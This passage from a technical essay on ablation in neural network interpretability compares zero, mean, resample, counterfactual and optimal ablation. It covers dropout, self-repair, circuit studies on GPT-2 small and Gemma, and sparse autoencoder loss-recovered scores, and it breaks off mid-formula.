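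In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Houjun Liu, John Bauer and Christopher Manning pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia on a single pass through the data, with and without dropout. The models did better on downstream tasks without it. Developers therefore have little reason to use dropout in pretraining unless they want to be able to remove parts of the model, as with LayerSkip.

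### Zeroing single neurons after dropout

Dropout matches ablation most closely when the ablated component is a single neuron, because dropout also zeroed individual neurons during training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They then zeroed more and more neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training images.

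Accuracy barely fell until the share of zeroed neurons reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, soon lost accuracy. Those trained on the correct labels lost much less, and about the same amount at all three dropout rates.

Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to protect a memorising network against ablation only up to the dropout rate used in training, because the network can keep just enough copies of each piece of information to withstand that rate. At a rate of 0.1, dropout removes all three copies of a piece of information in only 0.1% of passes, so a fourth copy would help little. Zeroing half of all neurons removes all three with a probability of 12.5%.

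Zeroing half of the neurons was equally unfamiliar to both kinds of network, but it damaged one far more than the other. The damage therefore depends on how the network stores what it has learned as well as on how far the ablation departs from training.

The experiment didn't include a network trained without dropout, so it can't show how much of the robustness below the training rate came from dropout. Morcos and colleagues did compare networks with and without batch normalisation, which standardises activations using averages over a mini-batch. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it were consistently more robust to zeroed feature maps (the outputs of single filters in an image network). Batch normalisation doesn't switch anything off during training, so this extra robustness didn't come from training with parts missing.

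### Why zero can do less damage than the mean

In the same CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. The results for massive activations were the reverse, since zeros ruined several models and means were harmless. Morcos and colleagues don't explain their result, but a possible reason is that these networks use ReLU units, whose most common value may be zero.

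If a unit outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. The table compares replacing the unit's output with zero and replacing it with the mean.

| | Replaced by 0 | Replaced by the mean, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs on which the output changes | 10% | 100% |
| Average size of the change | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Average squared change | 10 | 9 |

The mean always gives a lower average squared error than zero, but it changes the output on every input. If a researcher sets hundreds of usually inactive units to their means, every image produces hundreds of weak signals at once. Later units with thresholds may react badly to that combination.

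This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by checking whether zero's advantage is largest for the feature maps that are most often inactive. However, Morcos and colleagues replaced whole feature maps, with a separate mean for each element, and a whole map may rarely be zero even if each element often is. The explanation also doesn't apply to attention heads, whose outputs have no such resting value unless the head uses an attention sink.

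### Removing whole blocks from residual networks

Residual networks can tolerate missing blocks even if training never removed any. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 54-block ResNet on CIFAR-10 without stochastic depth and deleted one block at a time. Deleting a block leaves its skip connection in place, which is the same as zeroing the block's output. Most deletions made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a larger but still modest effect. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave comparable results.

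For contrast, Veit and colleagues removed single layers from VGG, an older design without skip connections, and its accuracy fell to chance every time. This is weak evidence about zeros, because removing a layer did not set any component's output to zero. The next layer received the output of the layer before the removed one instead of the output it was trained on.

Veit and colleagues explain why the network tolerates losing a block by rewriting it as a collection of paths. Each path runs through some blocks and skips the others, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths. Deleting one block removes half of the paths, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path. The deletion also affects the remaining paths, because every later block is nonlinear and now receives a different sum as its input.

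The result shows that the shift caused by a zero output was mostly harmless, not that a zero output was in distribution. Training never skipped a block, and Veit and colleagues expected the networks to break, since removing any layer changes the inputs of all later ones. When they swapped blocks, so that some received inputs from a quite different depth, the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. The tolerance therefore extends to changes that involve no zeros.

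These networks may tolerate losing a block partly because they have 54 blocks, each of which may supply only a small part of the final sum. Batch normalisation may also help. It uses fixed averages at test time, so removing a block doesn't rescale everything else as it can in a transformer. A language model in which one early block writes massive activations may not be as tolerant.

The tolerance also has limits. Deleting 10 random blocks raised the network's error from about 6% to around 20%. Veit and colleagues describe this as a slight drop in performance, although the error more than tripled. Deleting 20 blocks reduced performance severely.

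Familiarity with zeros seems to matter little when only one block is deleted. Veit and colleagues repeated their single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth and found only a slight improvement, mainly for the blocks that reduce resolution. The ordinary network already lost almost nothing from these deletions, so there was little room for improvement.

The difference between normal training and stochastic depth appears when many blocks are missing. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, compared 110-layer ResNets trained each way, looking for a network that could skip blocks to save power on small devices. For each number of skipped blocks, they tested many selections of blocks, and the network trained with stochastic depth kept a much higher average accuracy. Stochastic depth regularly removes a dozen or more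 blocks at once during training, so it exposes the network to combinations of missing blocks that do not occur in normal training.

Accuracy still depended heavily on which blocks were missing. In one example with 37 of the 54 blocks skipped, the best selection was almost 50 percentage points more accurate than the worst. With the survival probabilities of Huang and colleagues, an average training pass skips about 14 blocks, so 37 would be far outside the usual range. Stochastic depth makes the absence of any one block familiar, but not every combination of absences. Circuit studies that ablate everything outside a small circuit remove most of a network's components, which could produce unfamiliar activations even in a model trained with layer dropout.

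Korol and colleagues chose which blocks to skip by removing each one on its own and ranking the blocks by how much accuracy fell, which amounts to a zero-ablation score. This ranking worked better than the alternatives they tried, including weight size and random search, so the scores had some practical value in networks trained with missing blocks. However, scoring blocks one at a time ignores how they depend on each other, so the scores were an incomplete guide.

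### Redundancy as the price of familiar zeros

Li and Janson consider dropout as a possible way to prevent spoofing, the damage caused by the replacement value. If training often sets a component to zero, later layers can learn to treat zero as a sign that the component carries no information. Zero ablation would then measure only the effect of deletion. But they advise against relying on this, for two reasons.

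Retraining a network with dropout produces a different network, so scores that are accurate for the retrained network may not apply to the original. This problem doesn't arise when the model being explained was trained with layer dropout from the start.

Their other reason is that training now also minimizes the loss with components missing, which discourages the network from depending on any one component. They expect the network to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to say where anything happens. They say the measurements become more "accurate" but may become less "useful".

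To see the size of the effect, suppose the output should equal a signal of size 1, and training drops each component with probability 0.2 and multiplies the kept ones by 1/0.8. The signal can come from one component or from several in equal shares.

| Components sharing the signal | Average squared error during training | Squared change when one is zeroed | Squared change when all are zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
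| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 1 |

Sharing the signal among ten components cuts the training error to a tenth. The complete network computes the same thing in all three cases, but with ten components each one has an ablation score of only 0.01. These scores add up to 0.1, while zeroing all ten components together gives a score of 1. Each individual score correctly measures the effect of losing that component, but none indicates that the group is essential.

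Li and Janson argue this point without testing it, but there is theoretical support. Hayou and Ayed (2021), in *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth*, derive an approximation to the loss that stochastic depth minimises:

training loss ≈ loss of the average network + (1/2L) · Σ p(l) · (1 − p(l)) · g(l)

The average network multiplies each block by its survival probability. With a squared-error loss, g(l) is about twice the average squared change in the output when block l is removed. Up to a constant, this is the block's zero-ablation score, so stochastic depth directly penalises high scores. The factor p(l) · (1 − p(l)) peaks at 0.25 for a survival probability of 0.5, then falls to 0.16 at 0.8 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so blocks that training rarely skips are penalised almost not at all.

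The formula is a second-order approximation for a ResNet with scaled-down blocks, and it does not determine how a network lowers the penalty. The network could build in redundancy, as Li and Janson expect, or make some blocks contribute less. In either case, a low score in a network of this kind is partly a result of the training method.

Evidence from ordinary networks suggests that computation does spread when training removes important neurons. In *Excitation Dropout*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018) dropped neurons with a probability that rose with their contribution to the current prediction, from zero for a neuron that contributed nothing to one for a neuron responsible for the whole prediction. Compared with standard dropout, the method left 77% fewer filters whose weights had hardly changed during training. The resulting networks were also much more robust to the removal of neurons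 at test time, whether those neurons were the most relevant, the least relevant or chosen at random.

Dropout doesn't always make units independent of each other. Helmbold and Long prove that it can produce negative weights even when the correct output is simply the sum of the inputs. They regard this as a form of co-adaptation, in which units rely on one another, although dropout is often said to prevent co-adaptation. They also construct a network whose average loss is 54 with dropped units and 64 with all units on. Dropout training aims for good performance with units missing, which doesn't guarantee good performance from the complete network.

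Li and Janson's claim that zero becomes a fair signal of absence also needs a qualification for ReLU neurons. Suppose a neuron is inactive on half of all inputs and dropout removes it in 10% of passes. Its output is then zero in 55 of every 100 passes, and in 50 of those it would have been zero without dropout. Unless later layers can distinguish the two cases using other neurons, they should treat a zero as evidence that the neuron's feature is absent from the input. Zeroing the neuron on an input that contains the feature would then still give them false evidence. The signal is clearer for a component whose normal output is never near zero, such as a whole block with a large mean.

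### Self-repair without dropout

Dropout also seemed a natural explanation for self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, other heads partly replaced their function. The researchers called these backup heads and suspected that dropout had caused them, since a network that often loses parts of its computation benefits from redundancy.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout, so this explanation can't be right for that model. The model has the same architecture and training set-up as DeepMind's Chinchilla. The researchers tested it on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

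They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with its total effect, which includes the response of later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller because later layers made up for part of the loss. Without this compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

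To measure this compensation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle layers, the compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating a layer that contributes 2 logits would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit between a layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. It was incomplete at every layer past the 13th. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the answer through later layers.

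Some of this compensation comes from reduced erasure rather than from backup heads. McGrath and colleagues use "erasure" to describe a later MLP block lowering the logit of a token that earlier layers have promoted. For example, if an attention layer adds 3 to the right answer's logit, an MLP block might respond by subtracting 1. Once the attention layer is ablated, the MLP block has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no component has taken over the lost function. Attention layers accounted for a considerable part of the response when the ablated layer was early, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP blocks that erased less, so the figure of 92% is not evidence for backup heads.

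McGrath and colleagues write that their result disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but it doesn't rule out that dropout contributed in GPT-2, where it could have disabled a name-copying head in many training passes by cutting a single attention link. Measuring dropout's contribution would require two models that differ only in dropout.

Later work has looked for mechanisms that don't depend on dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. Self-repair was incomplete, and it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overshot the original effect. They traced part of the self-repair to rescaling in the final normalisation layer and part to small sets of neurons that erased less after the ablation. Neither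 mechanism requires a spare component that training prepared for the loss of a head.

It is still unclear why training produces such responses. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components occasionally fail during training, and they also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as a suggested explanation. Whatever the cause, self-repair means that a small ablation loss gap is not evidence that the replacement value was familiar.

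## How far does zero ablation distort measured importance?

A large ablation loss gap is as hard to interpret as a small one, because it combines the effects of deletion and spoofing. Measuring how much zero ablation exaggerates importance requires estimating the two effects separately. Li and Janson proposed a way to do this and compared it with the usual methods on every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small.

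### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well the network could have performed at best without the component. They take "without" to mean that the replacement value carries no information about the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all meet this condition, because zero and the mean are the same for every input and resample ablation takes its value from an unrelated input. All three methods therefore remove the same information, so any difference between their scores must come from something else.

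Deletion is the damage from losing the information in the component's output, and spoofing is the damage from what the replacement value adds. The replacement may resemble the component's output on some other input, so that the network processes the current input as if it were that one. Or it may conflict with the output of the other components and produce activations that never occurred in training, which the network has not learned to handle.

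An appendix to the paper illustrates the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and depends on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the classifier should assign each label a probability of 50%. If a researcher instead replaces the component's output on x with its output on x′, the classifier confidently gives the wrong label.

Suppose the intact classifier gives the right label a probability of 99%. The KL divergence is then 0.64 for an even split and 4.50 for an equally confident mistake. Resample ablation would insert the wrong output half of the time and the right one otherwise, so its average divergence is 2.25, about three and a half times the 0.64 from deletion alone.

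Zero ablation can do the same damage in this classifier even if zero is in distribution, so spoofing doesn't require an out-of-distribution value. If the component outputs 0 for x and 1 for x′, setting it to zero makes the classifier label every input as x. The classifier then mislabels x′ with high confidence, and the average divergence is again 2.25.

### Optimal ablation

Since different constants spoof to different degrees, Li and Janson choose the one that does the least damage. For a constant a, let g(a) be the ablation loss gap when the component always outputs a:

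g(a) = average over x of L( M(x, a), M(x) )

M(x) is the intact network's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output set to a, and L is the loss, here the KL divergence. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g(a). There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

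They prove that no replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss gap. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let A be the replacement value, which may be random, as in resample ablation. The loss gap is the average of L( M(X, A), M(X) ) over both the input X and the value A.
2. Consider only the cases in which A takes a particular value a. Because A is independent of X, the inputs in these cases have the same distribution as before, so the average loss is g(a).
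3. By definition, g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any a.
4. The loss gap is the average of g(A) over the possible values of A. An average can't be lower than the lowest value, so it is at least g(a*).

The second step fails if the replacement depends on the input, because the replacement could then equal the original output and make the gap zero. So the proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a paired input that differs only in the information under study.

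In the earlier example, a unit computes ReLU(c + s − 5), where the component under study supplies c, which is 4.9 or 5.1, and s is 0 or 1. Replacing c with 5.025, the optimal constant, minimises the mean squared change in the unit's output.

| Replacement for c | Damage | Excess over the optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant, 5.025 | 0.0069 | 0 |
| Mean, 5 | 0.0075 | 0.0006 |
| Resampled value | 0.0125 | 0.0056 |
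| Zero | 0.5075 | 0.5006 |

All four replacements remove all the information c carries about the input, so the excess damage comes from the choice of replacement value. This excess makes up almost 99% of the damage under zero ablation.

### Results for GPT-2 small

Li and Janson measured the loss gap for all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks on prompts whose answer is the indirect object, such as "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John at the store. They ablated one component at a time with each of six methods. Counterfactual ablation replaced the component's output with its output on the same sentence with other names chosen at random. Counterfactual mean ablation used the average output over many such altered sentences.

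They set the mean and the optimal constant separately for each token position, so a component's output could be replaced with one value at the first name and another at the last word. They calculated the means from 20,000 prompts.

| Method | Mean loss gap over all components | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
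| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, the loss gap from zero ablation is about nine times the gap from optimal ablation. The factor is between five and six for resample ablation and about three for mean ablation. If the optimal-ablation gap is a fair estimate of the effect of deletion, nearly 90% of the typical zero-ablation loss gap is unrelated to the information the component carried.

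For the median component, counterfactual ablation gives nearly the same gap as optimal ablation, but its average gap is more than eight times as large. A few components must therefore have counterfactual gaps far above their optimal gaps. The averages mostly reflect these components, so the median better describes an ordinary head.

### Similar average damage, different order

Zero and resample ablation do almost the same damage on average, differing by about 4%, but they rank the components very differently. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, ignoring the size of the scores. It is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation is 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

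This is likely because the two methods exaggerate importance for different reasons. The damage from resampling depends on how much a component's output varies between inputs. Components with highly variable outputs often carry a lot of information, so resampling tends to exaggerate most for components that really are important. The damage from zero ablation also depends on the component's average output, which carries no information about the particular input. The table shows three invented heads, where resampling doubles each score and zero ablation adds an amount that depends on the head's constant output.

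| Head | Deletion only | Resample ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a large constant output | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B, with no constant output | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C, with a small constant output | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Both methods double the average, but resample ablation still ranks the heads correctly, while zero ablation ranks the least informative head first. The ranking matters because researchers often use ablation scores to decide which heads to study. They would still choose the right heads if a method exaggerated every score by the same factor.

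Rank correlation gives all 156 components equal weight, including the many that hardly affect the task, so the figure of 0.590 doesn't show whether zero ablation misranks the few most important heads. Random differences among unimportant components can't fully explain the low figure, though, since mean and resample ablation were tested on the same components and scored above 0.82. The correlation between the logarithms of the loss gaps, which takes their size into account, is also lower for zero ablation (0.626) than for mean ablation (0.831) or resample ablation (0.826).

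### How much the comparison proves

The proof guarantees that optimal ablation has the lowest loss gap in any network, so the finding is how much lower the gap is. The proof doesn't rule out a tie, since zero ablation would do equally well for a component whose best constant is zero.

The rank correlation is better evidence because the method does not guarantee it. Li and Janson chose each constant to minimise the loss, without using the counterfactual scores, and the resulting ranking still agreed best with those scores. But counterfactual ablation is an imperfect reference. The altered sentence shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value still carries information about the input. In their conference talk, Li and Janson note that counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation but leads to a higher loss. They take this as evidence that most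 of the loss comes from spoofing. If they are right, the counterfactual scores also reflect a good deal of spoofing.

A second check uses the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand for this task. Li and Janson searched automatically for small sets of connections that reproduce the network's predictions when everything else is ablated. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-found one and 84% to 85% lower loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson argue that the other methods made the hand-found circuit look worse than it was, since it rests on a detailed study of what each head does. They didn't include zero ablation in this test.

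Because the constant is fitted to the loss, it could overfit the prompts. In another experiment, on how a model recalls facts, Li and Janson fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the remaining 40%, but they do not mention such a split for the comparison in GPT-2 small. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain a ninefold difference, because a constant for one head has only 64 numbers per token position and a short program can generate as many prompts for this comparison as needed.

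A more serious problem is that the fitted constant may not be neutral. Nothing keeps it close to the component's normal outputs, so it could itself be out of distribution. It might even activate a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a network with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. However, Wang and colleagues found backup heads for this task in the same model. If a constant activates such heads, the optimal gap understates what the network lost, and part of the excess attributed to spoofing is actually due to deletion.

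The optimal gap can also overstate a component's importance. If a component always conveys precise information, there may be no value that is neutral for later layers. Any constant would then pass them some false information, so even the optimal gap would include some spoofing.

The narrowness of the task also affects what counts as information. Every prompt in the comparison calls for a name, so a head that signals "a name comes next" would give much the same output each time. Mean and optimal ablation preserve that output and give the head a score near zero, while zero ablation removes it and gives the head a high score. Li and Janson's method counts this damage as spoofing because the signal doesn't distinguish one of these prompts from another, though it would be useful information on ordinary text. Some of zero ablation's excess score could therefore reflect a function the head performs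 for the network that doesn't vary within this task.

Two features of the experiment may have made zero ablation look better than it usually is. Li and Janson didn't ablate the first position of each prompt, because it always holds the same padding token and so can't carry information about the input. Massive activations typically occur at the first token, so zeroing a component there as well, as many studies do, could cause much more damage. The experiment also used GPT-2. If OpenAI trained that model with dropout, some of its heads sometimes produced near-zero outputs during training, unlike the heads of most recent language models.

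The excess is damage that a better constant would avoid, but that damage need not come from zero being out of distribution. In the classifier that outputs 0 for x and 1 for x′, all of the excess comes from using 0, a normal output, on the wrong input. The comparison measures how much zero ablation exaggerates importance on one task in one small model, but not how much of the exaggeration is due to unfamiliar activations.

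### Larger circuits under zero ablation

If zero ablation exaggerates importance, it should make networks look harder to shrink than mean ablation does. García-Carrasco and colleagues found this when they ran their threshold-based pruning method on GPT-2 small with both.

At the same threshold, zero ablation generally kept more of the network. One task was to predict the last letter of an acronym, such as the O in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With zero ablation, the researchers could remove at most about 20% of the parameters (not counting the embeddings) before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation produced a network that was 33% smaller and still got every test prompt right, with all 12 MLP blocks but only 2 of the 144 attention heads. A network that was 66% smaller, with 3 heads and 6 MLP blocks, reached 83.6% accuracy.

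Zero ablation also gave less consistent results, since repeated runs with the same threshold produced networks of different sizes and accuracies. The researchers found the same two patterns on the indirect-object task and on a task where the model must produce a year that comes after a given one.

García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference to zeroed components being more likely to push later components out of distribution. They didn't measure this, and there is another explanation. All the prompts for a task followed a single template, with the same kind of word in the same place. The average output at the last position of an acronym prompt can therefore contain much of the information the task requires, such as that a capital letter comes next. Mean ablation keeps this information in the smaller network as a constant, whereas under zero ablation the remaining components have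 to produce it. The 142 missing heads may have contributed something useful that was the same on every prompt.

The researchers also compared the surviving heads with the circuits that earlier studies had found by hand, and the match was generally worse under zero ablation. They suggest that zero ablation also retains supporting heads that the task needs but earlier studies hadn't counted as part of the circuit, such as those that pass on information about word positions. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose. Someone studying what distinguishes one acronym from another can ignore these heads, but the circuit needs them to run on its own.

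### Conclusions that don't depend on the method

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They repeated their tests with mean ablation, averaging each component's output over altered prompts for the same task.

They measured necessity and the specificity gap. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost when they ablate the circuit rather than a random set of components of the same size and composition, as a share of the intact accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate other tasks' circuits. They found the circuits with integrated gradients and relevance patching, which both use gradients to estimate each component's effect.

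| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Both main conclusions about ablation still held. Ablating a circuit made of heads and MLP blocks damages other tasks almost as much as its own, while the damage from ablating a circuit made of single neurons is much more specific to its own task. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between the accuracy losses under the two methods was 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks. For neurons, it was 0.86 with integrated gradients and 0.80 with relevance patching.

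Some individual figures did change. The necessity of the neuron circuits found by relevance patching fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the version trained to follow instructions. Zero ablation could not have affected the study's third conclusion, that circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples of a task while neuron circuits mostly don't. That conclusion depends on which units the gradient methods select, and neither method uses zeros.

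This agreement is compatible with the large differences in GPT-2 small, because the two studies measured different things. Li and Janson scored single components by a divergence that responds to any change in the predictions. Li and Subramani ablated whole groups and counted wrong answers. Once the network has given a wrong answer, further damage has no effect on accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical circuit found by integrated gradients contains 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and removing so many would probably make the answers wrong whatever values replaced their outputs.

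Comparing the circuit with a random control also reduces the distortion. Suppose zeroing any set of this size lowers accuracy by 30 points through general disruption, and zeroing the circuit lowers it by another 40. Subtracting the control's loss from the circuit's total loss of 70 leaves 40. If mean ablation causes only 5 points of general disruption, the circuit's total loss could be 45, and the difference would still be 40. A study that compares groups in this way depends less on the choice of replacement than one that reports the raw score of a single head.

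### A feature that lost its head

An informal experiment shows how the choice of ablation method can change a claim about a single head. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

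A hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and picked a feature that responds when a word or phrase appears a second time. To find the attention head that drives this feature, the hobbyist ablated that layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences containing a repeated token. The table shows how much the feature's activation changed for four of the heads.

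| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 seems to be the main cause of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly strengthens the feature, and removing head 2 changes it the most. The hobbyist had drafted a write-up that said head 3 was the feature's source, but withdrew the claim after seeing the mean ablation result.

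The simplest explanation is that head 3 adds a roughly constant vector that pushes the feature above its activation threshold. But the mean was computed over the same artificial sequences, which all contained a repetition. If head 3 responds to repetition, the mean would include part of that response, and mean ablation would preserve it. Averaging over sequences without repetition would have better tested whether head 3 detects repetition.

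The methods agreed about a second feature, which seemed to respond to parallel phrasing. Ablating head 6 reduced its activation by about 30% with either method. The experiment was informal and covered only one layer of one model, and the hobbyist didn't try resample ablation. It shows that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion, but not how often that happens.

### Zero ablation as the floor of a score

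Zero ablation can also distort results that aren't about the importance of a component. To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers often replace the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network predicts text. A score called "loss recovered" puts this on a scale from the loss with the activations ablated (0%) to the loss of the intact network (100%):

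loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

If the ablated loss comes from zero ablation, any exaggerated damage widens the gap between the intact and ablated loss, which makes the autoencoder's error look smaller. Suppose the intact loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3. The table shows the score for this autoencoder, and for a worse one that raises the loss to 3.6, at two different values of the ablated loss.

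| Ablated loss | Score with a reconstructed loss of 3.3 | Score with a reconstructed loss of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 85% | 70% |

With a floor of 12, the first autoencoder seems nearly perfect, and the second, which adds twice as much loss, scores only about three points lower. With a floor of 5, the same two autoencoders are 15 points apart.

Measurements of massive activations suggest how high the floor can be. When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed a few entries in LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729, raising the loss from about 1.6 to 8.7. If the floor were 8.7, an autoencoder that doubled the model's perplexity would still score 90%. In LLaMA2-7B, the perplexity became too large to represent, and if the floor were infinite, every autoencoder with a finite loss would score 100%.

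The score still ranks autoencoders correctly if they reconstruct the same activations in the same network, because they share the same floor. It is unreliable for comparisons between layers or models, where the floor can differ. For example, if two networks both have an intact loss of 3.0, an autoencoder that adds 0.6 to the loss scores 93.3% in a network with a floor of 12, while one that adds 0.3 scores 85% in a network with a floor of 5. The worse reconstruction scores higher because zero ablation raises the loss more in its network.

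Reporting the rise in loss, 0.3 or 0.6 in this example, avoids the problem because it needs no floor. Another option is to report the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction fails to explain. Li and Subramani found that this share ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22 for the publicly released autoencoders they used with Gemma 2 2B. A reconstruction that always returned the mean activation would leave 100% unexplained, so this measure uses the mean as its floor instead of zero. But it counts errors in every direction equally, whether or not later layers use that direction, so it can't replace a measurement of the loss.

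## What does mean ablation repair, and where does it fail?

An ablation can also set activations to their mean instead of zero. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation for their study of GPT-2 small after finding zero ablation noisy. The noise may arise because later components rely on the average output as a kind of bias term.

### Computing the mean

Mean ablation takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference distribution, such as a set of prompts for the task.
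2. Run the intact network on inputs from it and record the component's output at every token position.
3. Average the recorded outputs, separately for each position if the positions play different roles.
4. Run the network on the test inputs with this average in place of the component's output.

Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 indirect-object prompts, but the prompts differ in length, so only a few reach the last positions. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own output, and substituting it removes nothing. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt and used one mean for all of them.

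The size of this leak depends on the number of prompts, n. Let V be the variance of the component's output, meaning its average squared distance from the true mean. If the test prompt is one of the n prompts, the average squared distance between its output and the computed mean is V · (1 − 1/n). If it isn't, this average is V · (1 + 1/n), because the computed mean then contains random error of its own.

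| Prompts in the mean | Test prompt included | Test prompt not included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2V |
| 2 | 0.5V | 1.5V |
| 7 | 0.86V | 1.14V |
| 20,000 | V | V |

Mean ablation with a small reference set tends to understate the damage if the set contains the test prompts and to overstate it if it doesn't. If the set is a single prompt other than the test prompt, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation.

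According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues computed their means from about seven prompts per sentence template, none of which were test prompts. When Miller and colleagues repeated the test of the 26-head circuit using means from larger sets of prompts, the circuit kept more of the intact network's logit difference each time the set grew. One would expect this if the small set had added random error to the replacement of every head outside the circuit.

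The first position needs separate treatment because it holds a padding token, which Li and Janson regard as part of the architecture. A separate mean for each position leaves a component's output at this token unchanged, because that output is the same for every prompt.

Replacing an activation with a single mean over all positions would change it, sometimes drastically. In LLaMA2-7B, one entry of the residual stream is about 2,557 at the first token, while a typical entry is 0.2. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, the large entry averages about 2.6. If a researcher replaces the output of the block that writes it with this pooled mean, the first token loses 99.9% of the value, almost the same as under zero ablation, and every other token receives a value more than ten times the typical size.

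The first full stop also carries massive activations in this model, but using a separate mean for each position doesn't solve the problem there because the full stop's position varies between texts. Suppose its activation is 1,000 and 5% of texts have their first full stop at position 12. The mean at position 12 is then about 50, which is far too small for those texts and far too large for the rest. Prompts built on one template avoid this because corresponding words appear at the same positions. For ordinary text, a researcher can compute separate means for the affected tokens, much as Owen and colleagues did for the first token.

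### What the mean leaves in place

Mean ablation keeps the component's fixed offset but doesn't preserve the length of the output. The average squared length of a component's output is the squared length of its mean plus V. If the mean has length 6 and the varying part has a typical length of 8, the output has a typical length of 10, and mean ablation shortens it to 6. The next normalisation layer will then usually scale up everything else in the stream, though less than after zero ablation.

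Mean ablation is the same as zero ablation when a component's outputs point equally in all directions. For example, a component might represent the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle around the origin. The mean of these points is the origin, so mean ablation sets the component's output to zero.

### When the mean is the best constant

Li and Janson describe a case in which no constant does less damage than the mean. It requires the network's output to depend linearly on the component's output and the damage to be measured as a squared error. With a single number for each quantity, the network computes:

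M(x, a) = m(x) · a + b(x)

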